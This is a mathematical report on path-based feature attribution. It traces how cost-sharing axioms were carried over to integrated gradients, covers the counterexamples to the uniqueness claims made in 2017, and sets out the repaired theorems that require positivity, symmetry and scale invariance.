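Suppose agent 1's demand rises from 1 to 3 while agent 2's stays at 1. The price of good 1 falls from 1/4 to 1/16, so agent 1's share falls from 1/4 to 3/16, even though the total cost rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

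| Method | Shares at (1, 1) | Shares at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | (1/4, 1/4) | (3/16, 9/16) |
| Serial | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4) |
| Shapley-Shubik | (1/4, 1/4) | (3/8, 3/8) |

The marginal costs of this function jump at zero, but adding a small constant to the denominator removes the jump and barely changes the shares.

Agent 1's share falls because the larger order tilts the straight line toward good 1. Good 1 is then more plentiful relative to good 2 at every stage, which lowers its marginal cost, and the lower price applies to the first unit as well as the extra two. An agent who needs one unit could order three, throw two away and save 1/16. If agent 1 ordered 100 units, the share would be less than 0.01.

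Integrated gradients gives the same numbers when C is a model and the baseline is zero. Moving the first feature from 1 to 3 raises the model's output and lowers that feature's attribution. Nobody pays an attribution, so there is no incentive to waste, but a smaller attribution does not mean that the feature moved less or that the output fell.

### How the serial shares depend on units

The serial method avoids this problem but is not scale invariant. The table again uses the cost (x₁ + x₂)² with demands of 1 and 2 in the original units. Only the unit for good 2 changes, and the cost function is adjusted to match, so the outputs and the total bill of 9 stay the same.

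| Unit for good 2 | Demand for good 2 | Good 1 pays | Good 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-units | 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Original units | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Pairs | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Dozens | 1/6 | 4.67 | 4.33 |

With pairs as the unit, both demands equal 1 and the serial path is a straight line, so the shares match the Aumann-Shapley shares. As the unit for good 2 shrinks, the path meets the demand for good 1 while the quantity of good 2 is still near zero, and the shares approach (1, 8). As the unit grows, the path meets the demand for good 2 first, and the shares approach (5, 4). A suitable choice of unit can produce any shares between these limits.

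This matters little for interchangeable goods, which have an obvious common unit, or for the pixels of an image, which share one brightness scale. But suppose a loan model uses an applicant's age, 40 years, and income, 60,000 dollars, with a baseline of zero for both. When age reaches its final value on the serial path, income is only 40 dollars, so the method is almost the same as changing age first and income second. If income is measured in millions of dollars, its final value is 0.06 and the order is reversed. Two analysts who use different units for income could therefore report very different attributions for the same model and applicant.

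Rescaling each feature by its spread in a data set would give the features comparable units, but the attributions would then depend on the data set.

### Rival extensions of the serial rule

Other extensions keep scale invariance and give up additivity. *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster, 1998) studies one of these, the Moulin-Shenker rule. It raises outputs so that all agents whose demands are not yet met pay at the same rate, which means each of their goods increases at a speed of one divided by its current marginal cost. The path therefore depends on the cost function as well as the demands.

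If C = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and the demands are (1, 2), the total cost is 5. The marginal costs are 1 + x₂ for good 1 and 1 + x₁ for good 2, so the equal payments of the Moulin-Shenker rule keep the outputs equal until (1, 1). The cost there is 3, so each agent has paid 1.5, and agent 2 pays the remaining 2. The serial path gives the same shares, (1.5, 3.5). Measuring good 2 in half-units changes the serial shares to (1.25, 3.75) but does not change the Moulin-Shenker shares.

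The drawback is that the Moulin-Shenker rule is not additive. A second invoice of 3x₁ + x₂ costs the agents 3 and 2 by itself, so separate invoices lead to total shares of (4.5, 5.5). If the supplier combines the invoices, the cost is 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂, and the rule gives (5, 5). No choice of path avoids this. Téjédo and Truchon cite a 1996 result by Kolpin that no extension of the serial rule to several goods is both additive and scale invariant.

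Koster also points out that the two extensions protect different agents. The Moulin-Shenker rule satisfies the serial principle, meaning that once agent 2 pays at least as much as agent 1, a further increase in agent 2's demand does not change agent 1's share. The serial path protects the agent with the numerically smaller demand, who may not have the smaller bill. With C = x₁ + 10x₂ + x₁x₂ and demands (2, 1), the serial path gives shares of (3.5, 10.5). Raising agent 2's demand to 2 increases agent 1's share to 4, although agent 2 was already paying three times as much.

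Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, strengthens scale invariance by requiring that shares stay the same under essentially any increasing change of scale, including nonlinear ones such as logarithms. The Shapley-Shubik method and the Moulin-Shenker rule meet this requirement, but the Aumann-Shapley method does not. If we measure good 2 in the earlier bill x₁x₂² by z = x₂², the cost becomes x₁z and the Aumann-Shapley shares change from (4/3, 8/3) to (2, 2). Integrated gradients can likewise give different answers for a model that takes income as input and an equivalent model that takes the logarithm of income.

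Sprumont defines two ordinal extensions of the serial rule. One, the axial serial rule, compares agents by what each agent's demand would cost alone, instead of by its size. Téjédo and Truchon generalize this idea to agents who each request several goods, some of which may be public.

### Groups that raise their demands together

Demand monotonicity restricts only how an agent's demand affects that agent's own share. Moulin and Sprumont (2005), in *On demand responsiveness in additive cost sharing*, also consider how it affects the other agents' shares. Their solidarity axiom requires that if agent i demands more, agent j does not pay more while another agent k pays less. This axiom leads to methods that divide the cost in proportion to rescaled demands. Like the uniform postage price, these methods violate dummy.

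Sprumont (2010), in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, characterizes Friedman and Moulin's version of the serial method. The key axiom is Group Demand Monotonicity, which the serial path does satisfy. It requires that when a group of agents raise their demands, not all of them pay less.

The Shapley-Shubik method satisfies demand monotonicity but not the group version. Suppose a firm needs a machine, priced at 1, once it produces at least half a unit of good 3 and at least two units of goods 1 and 2 combined. At demands (1, 1, 1), the firm needs the machine only if it serves all three agents, so each pays 1/3. If agents 1 and 2 both raise their demands to 2, the firm needs the machine whenever it serves agent 3 and at least one of the other two. This is the patent game with agent 3 as the patent holder, so agents 1 and 2 pay only 1/6 each.

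On the serial path, goods 1 and 2 rise together and reach a combined two units at t = 1, when good 3 is already past half a unit. Agents 1 and 2 each pay 1/2 both before and after they raise their demands. More generally, the group member whose original demand was smallest pays at least as much as before, because the serial path is unchanged until that member's output reaches its old level.

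## The 2017 claim that only path methods satisfy the attribution axioms

In 2011 Sun and Sundararajan applied the axioms of cost-sharing theory to changes in the value of any known formula, and in 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to neural networks. The 2017 paper relied on Friedman's theorem, which concerns costs that never fall as demand rises and shares that are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, and its attributions can be negative.

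### Attribution before neural networks

Sun and Sundararajan's examples come from business and sport. An advertiser's weekly spending is the number of clicks times the average price per click, and the advertiser wants to know how much each contributed to a change in spending. A basketball team's score depends in a similar way on minutes played, shots attempted and accuracy. These formulas are multilinear and known exactly rather than estimated from data.

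Fund managers already had a standard method for attributing the difference between two such products to their factors, but it left a remainder. Suppose a fund holds 60 in an asset class and earns 20%, while its benchmark holds 50 and earns 10%. The fund gains 12 and the benchmark 5, a difference of 7. The standard method credits 1 to the larger holding and 5 to the better return, and leaves 1 as an unexplained interaction. The straight-line formula credits 1.5 to the holding and 5.5 to the return, which add up to the whole difference.

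The choice of variables can matter more than the choice of method. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser whose price per click doubles from $1 to $2 on search pages and from 1 to 2 cents on other websites. Clicks stay at 100 on search pages but rise from 100 to 10,000 on other websites. Spending rises from $101 to $400, while the average price per click falls from 50.5 cents to about 4. If the formula uses the average price, it attributes about −$2,397 to price changes. If it treats the two kinds of advertising separately, it attributes +$150.50 to them. Only the second result reflects the doubling of both prices.

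One of the 2011 axioms, Conditional Nonnegativity, applies positivity to one variable at a time. If the function never decreases as variable i increases, and i does increase, then i's share cannot be negative. Sun and Sundararajan combine this with additivity and a local form of dummy, under which a variable with no effect between the initial and final values gets zero. They prove that on multilinear functions, every method with these properties gives the same shares as some weighted average over orders, with weights that may depend on the initial and final values.

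Even a curved path can give the same shares as an average of paths that raise one variable at a time. For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the path (t, t²) gives x₁ a share of ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 and x₂ the remaining 2/3. Raising x₂ first gives shares of (1, 0) and raising x₁ first gives (0, 1), so the curved path matches an average with weight 1/3 on raising x₂ first and 2/3 on raising x₁ first. For functions in general, Sun and Sundararajan wrote only that they "suspect" an analogue of Friedman's theorem holds.

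### Proposition 2 and its source

By 2017, the suspicion that only path methods satisfy the attribution axioms had become a proposition. Sundararajan and colleagues could not tell from experiments whether a fault lay in the attribution method or the network, so they turned to axioms, starting with two.

The 2017 paper's sensitivity axiom requires that if the baseline and input differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, but its gradient at the input is zero because the function is flat there.

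Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods, violate it because they replace derivatives with finite differences, which do not obey the chain rule. A method that depends only on the function, the input and the baseline satisfies implementation invariance.

Proposition 2 then states that "Path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy" implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues give no proof and refer the reader to Friedman. In a remark, they argue that the theorem carries over because cost sharing is mathematically the same as attribution from a baseline of zero. Because the proposition excluded all other methods, they could then argue that the straight line is the natural choice among paths.

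The proposition needs interpretation before anyone can test it. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing the Shapley-Shubik method, that mixtures of path methods satisfy the same axioms, so "path methods" has to include mixtures. They also describe paths that move monotonically from baseline to input, but their formal definition does not require monotonicity. Lundstrom and colleagues therefore read the proposition as a claim about mixtures of monotone path methods, which are the subject of Friedman's theorem.

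### Where the two settings differ

| | Friedman's theorem | Attribution for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Never falls when a coordinate rises | Can rise or fall |
| Baseline | Zero | Any input |
| Value at the baseline | Zero | Any number |
| Movement from the baseline | Coordinates only rise | Coordinates can rise or fall |
| Smoothness | Continuous first derivatives | Can have kinks |
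| Shares | Never negative | Can have either sign |

Several of these differences are harmless. A change of coordinates can move the baseline to zero and turn a falling coordinate into a rising one. Subtracting a constant makes the function zero at the baseline and, by dummy and linearity, leaves every share unchanged. Kinks raise separate problems, but the proposition fails even for smooth functions.

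The claim fails because of the table's last row. If a network's output is lower at the input than at the baseline, completeness requires at least one negative share, so attribution methods cannot ban them. But if negative shares are allowed for every function, a method can also assign them for functions that never decrease, and Friedman's theorem does not cover such methods.

### A path that doubles back

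Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with F = x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). Their path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0).

On the first leg x₂ rises while x₁ is zero, so F does not change and neither coordinate gets credit. On the second leg x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ is 1, which credits x₁ with 1. On the third leg x₂ falls back to zero while x₁ is 1, which credits x₂ with −1. The shares (1, −1) add up to the total change in F, which is zero.

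Like every path method, this one satisfies all four axioms in Proposition 2. But no mixture of monotone paths can produce its answer, because every monotone path gives shares of (0, 0) here. Since x₂ is zero at both ends, it stays at zero along any monotone path, and so does F.

The same path also violates the sensitivity axiom. If F is instead x₁(1 − x₂), it still rises from 0 to 1 between the same two points. On the second leg x₁ rises, but x₂ is 1, so F stays at 0 and x₁ gets no credit. On the third leg the fall in x₂ raises F from 0 to 1. The shares are therefore (0, 1), with all the credit going to x₂, even though its value is the same in the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues had inferred sensitivity from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this inference is valid only for monotone paths, not for paths in general.

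### The version with scale invariance

In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) made a similar claim, with scale invariance in place of implementation invariance, and also credited it to Friedman. Lundstrom and colleagues refute it with a path that goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then follows the diagonal to (1, 1). For x₁x₂², the loop contributes (−1, 1) and the diagonal (1/3, 2/3), so the shares are (−2/3, 5/3). For other baselines and inputs, they stretch the path to fit the box between the two points, which makes the method scale invariant. The stretched path never leaves that box, so the method also satisfies the sensitivity axiom.

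Blur integrated gradients, the method Xu and colleagues were defending, does not use a monotone path either. It starts from a completely blurred image and gradually sharpens it. A black pixel next to a white one starts near black, brightens as its neighbor blurs into it, and then darkens again. Even if their proposition had been correct for monotone paths, it would not have covered this method.

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) repeats the claim, citing Friedman as proof that only path methods satisfy completeness, additivity and dummy. It then recommends choosing the path by following the model's largest gradients. A method whose path depends on the function in this way generally breaks additivity, as the Moulin-Shenker rule does.

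### Adding positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the proposition by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. For continuously differentiable functions and a fixed baseline, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is a mixture of monotone path methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later restated the theorem for real-analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point.

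The proof reduces attribution to cost sharing. It first shows that only the function's behavior inside the box between baseline and input matters. If two functions agree there, their difference and its negative are both zero in the box. Neither decreases there, so positivity makes the shares of both non-negative. By linearity, the shares of one are the negatives of the shares of the other, so all of them are zero and the two original functions have the same shares. The path that doubled back violated this condition by leaving the box.

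The function F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 3) and input (1, 1), illustrates the remaining steps. From baseline to input, F rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ falls from 3 to 1.

Shift and reflect the coordinates so that both start at zero and rise. With y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 3 − x₂, the input becomes (1, 2) and the function becomes

F = 3y₁ − y₁y₂

This falls as y₂ rises, at a rate of at most 1 inside the box. Adding y₂ therefore gives a function that never falls there:

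G = 3y₁ − y₁y₂ + y₂

As Samet and Tauman had noted for cost functions, a large enough linear function always works when the original function is smooth.

G meets the conditions of Friedman's theorem, so its shares come from a mixture of monotone paths. The straight-line path gives shares of (2, 1). The added function y₂ has shares of (0, 2) under any method that satisfies dummy and completeness. By linearity, F's shares are the difference, (2, −1). Undoing the change of coordinates turns the paths back into monotone paths from (0, 3) to (1, 1). Applying integrated gradients directly to F also gives (2, −1).

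The second share is negative even though the method satisfies positivity. Positivity requires nonnegative shares only when the function never decreases from baseline to input, and here lowering x₂ decreases F.

Positivity also implies Sun and Sundararajan's condition for single variables. Suppose a smooth function never falls as coordinate i moves toward its input value. Adding a suitable linear function of the other coordinates makes the same true of every coordinate without changing i's share, so positivity makes that share nonnegative. The repair restores an axiom that the 2011 paper included and the 2017 paper left out.

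Requiring positivity also excludes some methods that people use, such as blur integrated gradients, which can violate it. Lundstrom and colleagues also discuss conductance, which measures how much a neuron inside a network contributes to the output. As the input moves along a straight line, the activations of the neurons in a layer trace their own path, and an activation may rise and then fall. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone paths are useful. The theorem does not settle whether a negative share is an error for a function that only rises, because that depends on what the path represents.

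### The conjecture about non-monotone paths

Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample was itself a path method, so they asked whether a weaker form of Proposition 2 might hold without positivity. They conjectured that the original four axioms characterize mixtures of path methods in which the paths may double back but none exceeds a fixed length.

Without the bound, a mixture may not give finite shares. For the function x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line gives (1/2, 1/2). If the path first circles the unit square clockwise, each trip adds (1, −1). Suppose a mixture makes 2 trips with probability 1/2, 4 trips with probability 1/4, 8 trips with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average share of x₁, so that share is infinite.

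The two results below are this report's own calculations. They suggest that the conjecture is right for grids, where inputs come in whole units, and wrong for smooth functions.

On a finite grid, linearity and dummy still make each share a weighted sum of the changes along the edges, and completeness still makes the weights a unit flow. Without positivity, the flow along an edge can be negative, meaning it runs backward. Such a flow splits into routes from start to finish and closed loops. If a loop carries 3 units of flow, a walk that goes around it six times with probability 1/2 produces the same flow on average. There are finitely many loops, so the lengths of the walks are bounded.

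The earlier example, with demands of two units of good 1 and one unit of good 2, shows this. One additive rule there required weights of 1, −1 and 1 on the three monotone paths, so it was not a mixture of them, but it does correspond to a single walk that doubles back. The walk adds good 2, adds one unit of good 1, removes good 2, adds the second unit of good 1 and adds good 2 again. For the cost x₁²x₂, the successive changes are 0, 1, −1, 0 and 4. Good 1 gets 1 + 0 = 1 and good 2 gets 0 − 1 + 4 = 3, as before.

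For smooth models there is a rule that no such mixture can reproduce. Choose a point p and a constant c other than zero, and change the first two integrated gradients shares to

A₁ = IG₁ + c · ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂(p)

A₂ = IG₂ − c · ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂(p)

The mixed second derivative measures how fast the slope in x₁ changes with x₂. It is linear in F, so the new rule is linear. If F does not depend on at least one of x₁ and x₂, the mixed derivative is zero, so the dummy axiom holds. The two extra terms cancel in the sum, so the completeness axiom holds. The rule depends only on the function, so it is implementation invariant.

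Now suppose the rule were a mixture of paths of length at most L. The share of x₁ could then never exceed L times the steepest slope of F in x₁. But the function

F = sin(kx₁) sin(kx₂)/k

has slopes between −1 and 1 everywhere, while its mixed second derivative at the origin is k. With p at the origin, c = 1, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the shares are as follows.

| k | Integrated gradients | Modified rule |
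|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.354, 0.354) | (1.354, −0.646) |
| 10 | (0.015, 0.015) | (10.015, −9.985) |
| 100 | (0.001, 0.001) | (100.001, −99.999) |

Whatever L is, a large enough k gives x₁ a share above it. The conjecture therefore fails for twice-differentiable models.

The rule is still a limit of path methods. Going clockwise once around a small square at p credits x₁ with roughly the square's area times the mixed derivative. Going n² times around a square with sides of 1/n covers a total area of 1, so the credit approaches the mixed derivative as n grows. But the path's length is at least 4n, so it grows without limit. On a finite grid, squares cannot shrink indefinitely.

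Lundstrom and colleagues state their conjecture for deep-learning models in general, including ReLU networks, which may have no second derivative at p. A small change extends the counterexample to them. Start from the Shapley-Shubik method, which needs only values of F, and consider

D(h) = F(h, h) − F(h, 0) − F(0, h) + F(0, 0)

with any other coordinates held fixed. In a network built from real-analytic functions and ReLU units, each ReLU is either on or off for all small enough h > 0, so D(h) is a power series in h. Its h² coefficient can replace the mixed derivative. It equals that derivative when F is smooth, it is linear in F, and it is zero when F ignores x₁ or x₂.

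Scale invariance does not exclude such rules either. For smooth models, let p be the midpoint between baseline and input, and let c be the product of the changes in x₁ and x₂. The extra term then does not depend on the units. It is also zero whenever only one coordinate changes, so the rule satisfies the sensitivity axiom.

### Positivity and continuity

Positivity excludes the modified rule. Adding x₁ + x₂ to the sine function makes it non-decreasing, but the rule still gives one variable a share far below zero when k is large. More generally, positivity bounds each share in terms of the function's first derivatives, so a small change in those derivatives can change the share only slightly. Without positivity, this kind of continuity has to be assumed separately.

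Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that for a twice-differentiable model, the other axioms (linearity, dummy and completeness) determine the attribution of its linear approximation around any chosen point. They do not determine the attribution of the remainder, and the extra term in the modified rule belongs to that remainder. To constrain that attribution, Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that two models with nearly equal outputs everywhere have nearly equal attributions.

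That assumption excludes integrated gradients too. The function sin(k²(x₁ − x₂))/k never exceeds 1/k in size, so for large k it is close to zero everywhere. But it is steepest along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the integrated gradients shares are (k, −k). A condition meant to include path methods has to compare the slopes of two models as well as their outputs.

*GRALIS* (2026) also assumes continuity. It proves that a linear and continuous attribution rule has a unique representation by weights, but only after one has chosen the space of marginal effects to which the weights apply. It does not derive a path from the axioms.

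Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, take the path as given and prove that the line integral is the only way to divide the change in F along it that meets their conditions. The main condition is that coordinate i's share depends only on its credit at each moment, which is ∂F/∂xᵢ times the rate at which xᵢ changes. Suppose another model has the same credits for i and zero credit for every other coordinate. By their version of the dummy axiom, the other coordinates get nothing, so by completeness i gets the whole change, which is the integral of its credits. By the main condition, i must get the same share in the original model.

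This argument needs a second model with exactly those credits, and Zhang and colleagues note that such a model may not exist when a path crosses itself. The modified rule avoids their conclusion in a different way, because a second derivative at p depends on the model's behavior away from the path.

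## The claim that the straight line is the only symmetry-preserving path

Even with positivity added, the basic axioms allow many paths. Sundararajan and colleagues favored the straight line because it is the simplest path to define and because it treats interchangeable features alike. In their Theorem 1, they turned the second reason into a uniqueness claim: "Integrated gradients is the unique path method that is symmetry-preserving."

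They define two variables as symmetric in a function "if swapping them does not change the function", as with x₁ and x₂ in the product x₁x₂ or in a logistic model of x₁ + x₂. A method is symmetry-preserving if it gives equal attributions to any two symmetric variables that have the same baseline and the same input value. For example, if both variables in the logistic model go from 0 to 1, they must receive the same attribution.

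Integrated gradients preserves symmetry, but so do many other path methods. Lerma and Lucas found a flaw in the 2017 proof and a counterexample to the theorem.

### What the proof tries to show

The idea of the proof is to find, for any path other than the straight line, a symmetric function for which that path gives symmetric variables unequal shares. If two coordinates are equal at the start and end of the path but differ somewhere in between, some symmetric function should give them unequal shares.

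The product x₁x₂ is often enough to show that a path does not preserve symmetry. On the earlier path (t, t²) from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ is ahead of x₂ between the endpoints and gets a share of 1/3, while x₂ gets 2/3. The coordinate that lags gets more credit because more of its increase happens when the other is already large.

The product does not expose every path, however. Consider a path that raises x₁ to 1/2, then x₂ all the way to 1, and then x₁ from 1/2 to 1. At first x₁ is ahead and later x₂ is, and for x₁x₂ the two effects cancel, so each coordinate gets 1/2. The remedy is a function that changes only during one of the two separations, such as

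F = min(x₁, ½) · min(x₂, ½)

This function stays at zero while x₁ rises alone, climbs to 1/4 as x₂ rises to 1/2, and is constant after that. The shares are (0, 1/4), so the path does not preserve symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues construct such a function for any two coordinates xᵢ and xⱼ that separate at a common value a and next meet at a common value b. Their function is 0 if the smaller coordinate is at most a, (b − a)² if the larger is at least b, and (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a) otherwise. Lerma and Lucas point out that the first two rules can conflict. For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the function at (0.1, 0.9) is 0 under the first rule and 0.16 under the second. Whichever rule takes precedence, the function has a jump, so a continuous network cannot compute it.

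Lerma and Lucas avoid the conflict by clipping each coordinate separately and then multiplying, as in the example with min(x, ½). But in their write-up, they treat the times at which the coordinates separate and meet as coordinate values. The 2023 preprint by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn contains a similar mistake, which they corrected in the 2025 journal version.

### The corrected theorem

Suppose two coordinates have the same baseline and the same input value. By Lerma and Lucas's theorem, a monotone path gives them equal shares of every symmetric function if and only if the two coordinates are equal at every point on the path.

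One direction has a short proof. If two coordinates are equal all along the path, a function that is symmetric in them has the same slope in both at every point on it. The coordinates also move at the same speed, so their shares are equal. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves this direction as a lemma.

For the other direction, assume that both coordinates rise, and suppose that xᵢ is ahead of xⱼ at some moment. Let t₁ be the last time before that moment when they were equal, and t₂ the first time after it when they are equal again. Both times exist because the coordinates are equal at the start and at the end. Let a be their common value at time t₁ and b their common value at time t₂. Now define

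g(x) = 0 if x ≤ a, x − a if a ≤ x ≤ b, and b − a if x ≥ b

and let F = g(xᵢ)g(xⱼ), which is symmetric. Before t₁ neither coordinate has passed a, so F is zero. After t₂ both are at least b, so F is constant. All the credit therefore comes from the stretch between t₁ and t₂, where xᵢ is ahead:

share of xᵢ = ∫ (γⱼ − a)γᵢ′ dt < ∫ (γᵢ − a)γᵢ′ dt = ½(b − a)²

share of xⱼ = ∫ (γᵢ − a)γⱼ′ dt > ∫ (γⱼ − a)γⱼ′ dt = ½(b − a)²

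with all integrals running from t₁ to t₂. The inequalities hold because γᵢ is larger than γⱼ on this stretch and neither speed is ever negative. One coordinate gets less than half of the total and the other gets more, so the path does not preserve symmetry. If a path happens to pause at one of the kinks of g, rounding off the corners leaves the argument intact.

The comparison with ½(b − a)² follows the journal version of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper. The 2017 proof compares γⱼ − a with γᵢ − a directly and leaves out the speeds. That is not enough, because the inequality holds for the stretch as a whole but can fail at particular moments. When xᵢ is moving and xⱼ is not, xᵢ receives all the credit even though it is ahead.

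### Paths between other points

The 2017 proof covers only a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. There, all coordinates have the same baseline value and the same input value, so they must move together along the diagonal. But a path method must supply a path for every baseline and input. From (0, 0) to (1, 2), the two input values differ, so the definition of symmetry does not restrict the path.

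In a grayscale image with a black baseline, for example, symmetry requires pixels of equal brightness to brighten together, but it doesn't restrict the relative timing of pixels with different brightness. A method could brighten all the dark gray pixels before any of the light gray ones and still preserve symmetry.

Lerma and Lucas's counterexample for two coordinates bends the straight line from p to q by an amount that depends on how different the coordinates are:

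γᵢ(t) = pᵢ + t(qᵢ − pᵢ) + t(t − 1) · K · sign(qᵢ − pᵢ)

K = (p₁ − p₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)²

If the coordinates have the same baseline and the same input value, then K = 0 and the path is straight, so the method preserves symmetry. But from (0, 0) to (1, 2), K = 1 and the path is (t², t² + t). For the function x₁x₂, this path gives shares of (7/6, 5/6), while the straight line gives (1, 1).

Lerma and Lucas included the sign function to make the paths monotone, but it does so only when K is no larger than the distance each coordinate travels. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), K = 4, and x₁ falls to −9/16 before it rises to 1. The counterexample doesn't depend on this, since many pairs of points do have a monotone curved path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a formula on the unit square whose paths are always monotone:

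γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Two coordinates with the same baseline and input value again move together. From (0, 0) to (1, 1/2), the path is (t, ½t^¼), which gives shares of (2/5, 1/10) for x₁x₂ instead of the straight line's (1/4, 1/4).

Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line for it. But cost-sharing theory already had a symmetry-preserving path with a serious purpose, called the serial path. Coordinates with the same baseline and input value stay equal all along it.

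The following check, which is original to this report, uses F = x₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 1, 2). Until t = 1, all three coordinates equal t, and each has a share of ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3. Then x₃ rises alone from 1 to 2, which increases F from 1 to 2 and adds 1 to the share of x₃.

| Path | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Straight line | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

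Both methods give x₁ and x₂ equal shares, as symmetry requires, but the size of those shares differs between the methods. The serial path also satisfies every other axiom in the 2017 paper, including the sensitivity axiom, so adding those axioms to Theorem 1 would not make it true.

### A stronger symmetry axiom

The definition applies only to coordinates with matching values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an extension to the other coordinates, called strong symmetry-preserving. If F is symmetric in two variables, then exchanging their baselines and their input values must exchange their shares. For x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, for example, the share of x₁ at (1, 2) must equal the share of x₂ at (2, 1). When the two variables have matching values, the exchange changes nothing, and the axiom reduces to the original one.

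The stronger axiom still does not force the path to be straight. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's counterexample follows the straight line everywhere except in two problems that are mirror images of each other:

- from (1, 0) to (2, 1), it first raises x₁ and then x₂;
- from (0, 1) to (1, 2), it first raises x₂ and then x₁.

For x₁x₂, the first path gives shares of (0, 2) and the second gives (2, 0), so exchanging the values exchanges the shares. The straight line gives (1/2, 3/2) and (3/2, 1/2).

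The axiom fails to single out the straight line because it only compares two problems. A method may choose any path for one of them as long as it uses the mirror image for the other. The serial path applies the same rule to every coordinate, so it satisfies even the stronger axiom for all baselines and inputs, which shows that the failure does not depend on choosing two unusual problems. For a smooth function, its shares also vary continuously with the input.

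### Adding scale invariance

Symmetry alone gives no way to compare coordinates that travel different distances, but a change of units does. If we measure x₃ in pairs in the serial example, the function becomes 2x₁x₂x₃ and the input becomes (1, 1, 1). All three variables are now symmetric and have equal values, so every symmetry-preserving method must give each of them 2/3. A scale-invariant method must also give the same shares before and after the change of units, which the serial method does not.

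Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this idea in their repaired theorem, which states that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry preservation and scale invariance. It is Theorem 3 in the 2023 preprint and Theorem 8 in the journal version.

The proof has two steps. The first uses a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. Every pair of coordinates has matching values, so by the corrected theorem all the coordinates move together along the diagonal. Their common speed may vary without affecting the shares.

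Next take any other baseline and input, such as (10, 5) and (30, 4). Measure each coordinate as the fraction of its journey completed:

u₁ = (x₁ − 10)/20, u₂ = 5 − x₂

Both fractions go from 0 to 1, even though x₂ itself falls. In these units the method follows the diagonal, so it agrees with integrated gradients. Neither method's shares depend on the units, so the two methods also agree in the original units. As in Friedman's result for scale-invariant rules, every path is a stretched copy of the path from all zeros to all ones, and stretching the diagonal gives the straight line from baseline to input.

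A coordinate whose baseline equals its input value needs separate treatment, because no change of units can rescale a difference of zero to 1. The preprint omits this case. The journal version covers it by noting that a monotone path keeps such a coordinate constant, so both methods give it a share of zero, and the argument applies to the remaining coordinates.

### Why the theorem needs a single monotone path

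The Shapley-Shubik method satisfies both symmetry preservation and scale invariance but differs from integrated gradients. The theorem does not apply to it because it is a mixture of paths. For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), raising the coordinates one at a time gives all the credit to the one raised last. Neither path preserves symmetry, but their average does. Only the average has to treat the two coordinates equally, so the proof places no constraint on the individual paths.

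Any weighted average of the Shapley-Shubik method and integrated gradients also satisfies both axioms. For the bill x₁x₂² at demands (1, 2), good 1's share can be anything from 4/3 to 2, depending on the weights. Anyone who uses the theorem to choose a method therefore needs a separate reason to insist on one path.

The reasons given are mostly practical. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn observe that a single path is the kind of mixture that takes the least computation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so the Shapley-Shubik method averages over 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. They also worry that the method evaluates the network on combinations of input and baseline unlike anything in its training data. These are good reasons to use integrated gradients, but they don't concern symmetry.

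The path also has to be monotone. We can check this with a path that doubles back, which is again our own calculation. In the unit square, the path first loops through (0, 0), (0, 1), (½, 1), (½, 0) and back to (0, 0). It then makes the mirror-image loop through (1, 0), (1, ½), (0, ½) and back to (0, 0), and finally follows the diagonal to (1, 1). We stretch the path to fit other baselines and inputs, which makes the method scale invariant.

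For a symmetric function, the second loop adds the same amount to the share of x₂ as the first adds to the share of x₁. Each loop returns to its starting point, so its contributions to the two shares sum to zero. The two loops therefore cancel, leaving only the equal shares from the diagonal. The loops need not cancel for a function that is not symmetric. On the bill x₁x₂² at (1, 2), the first loop adds (2, −2) and the second adds (−1, 1), which changes the straight-line shares from (4/3, 8/3) to (7/3, 5/3).

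Each condition in the repaired theorem is therefore necessary. The table lists a method that violates only the condition named.

| Condition violated | Method | Shares of x₁x₂² at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Serial path | (1/3, 11/3) |
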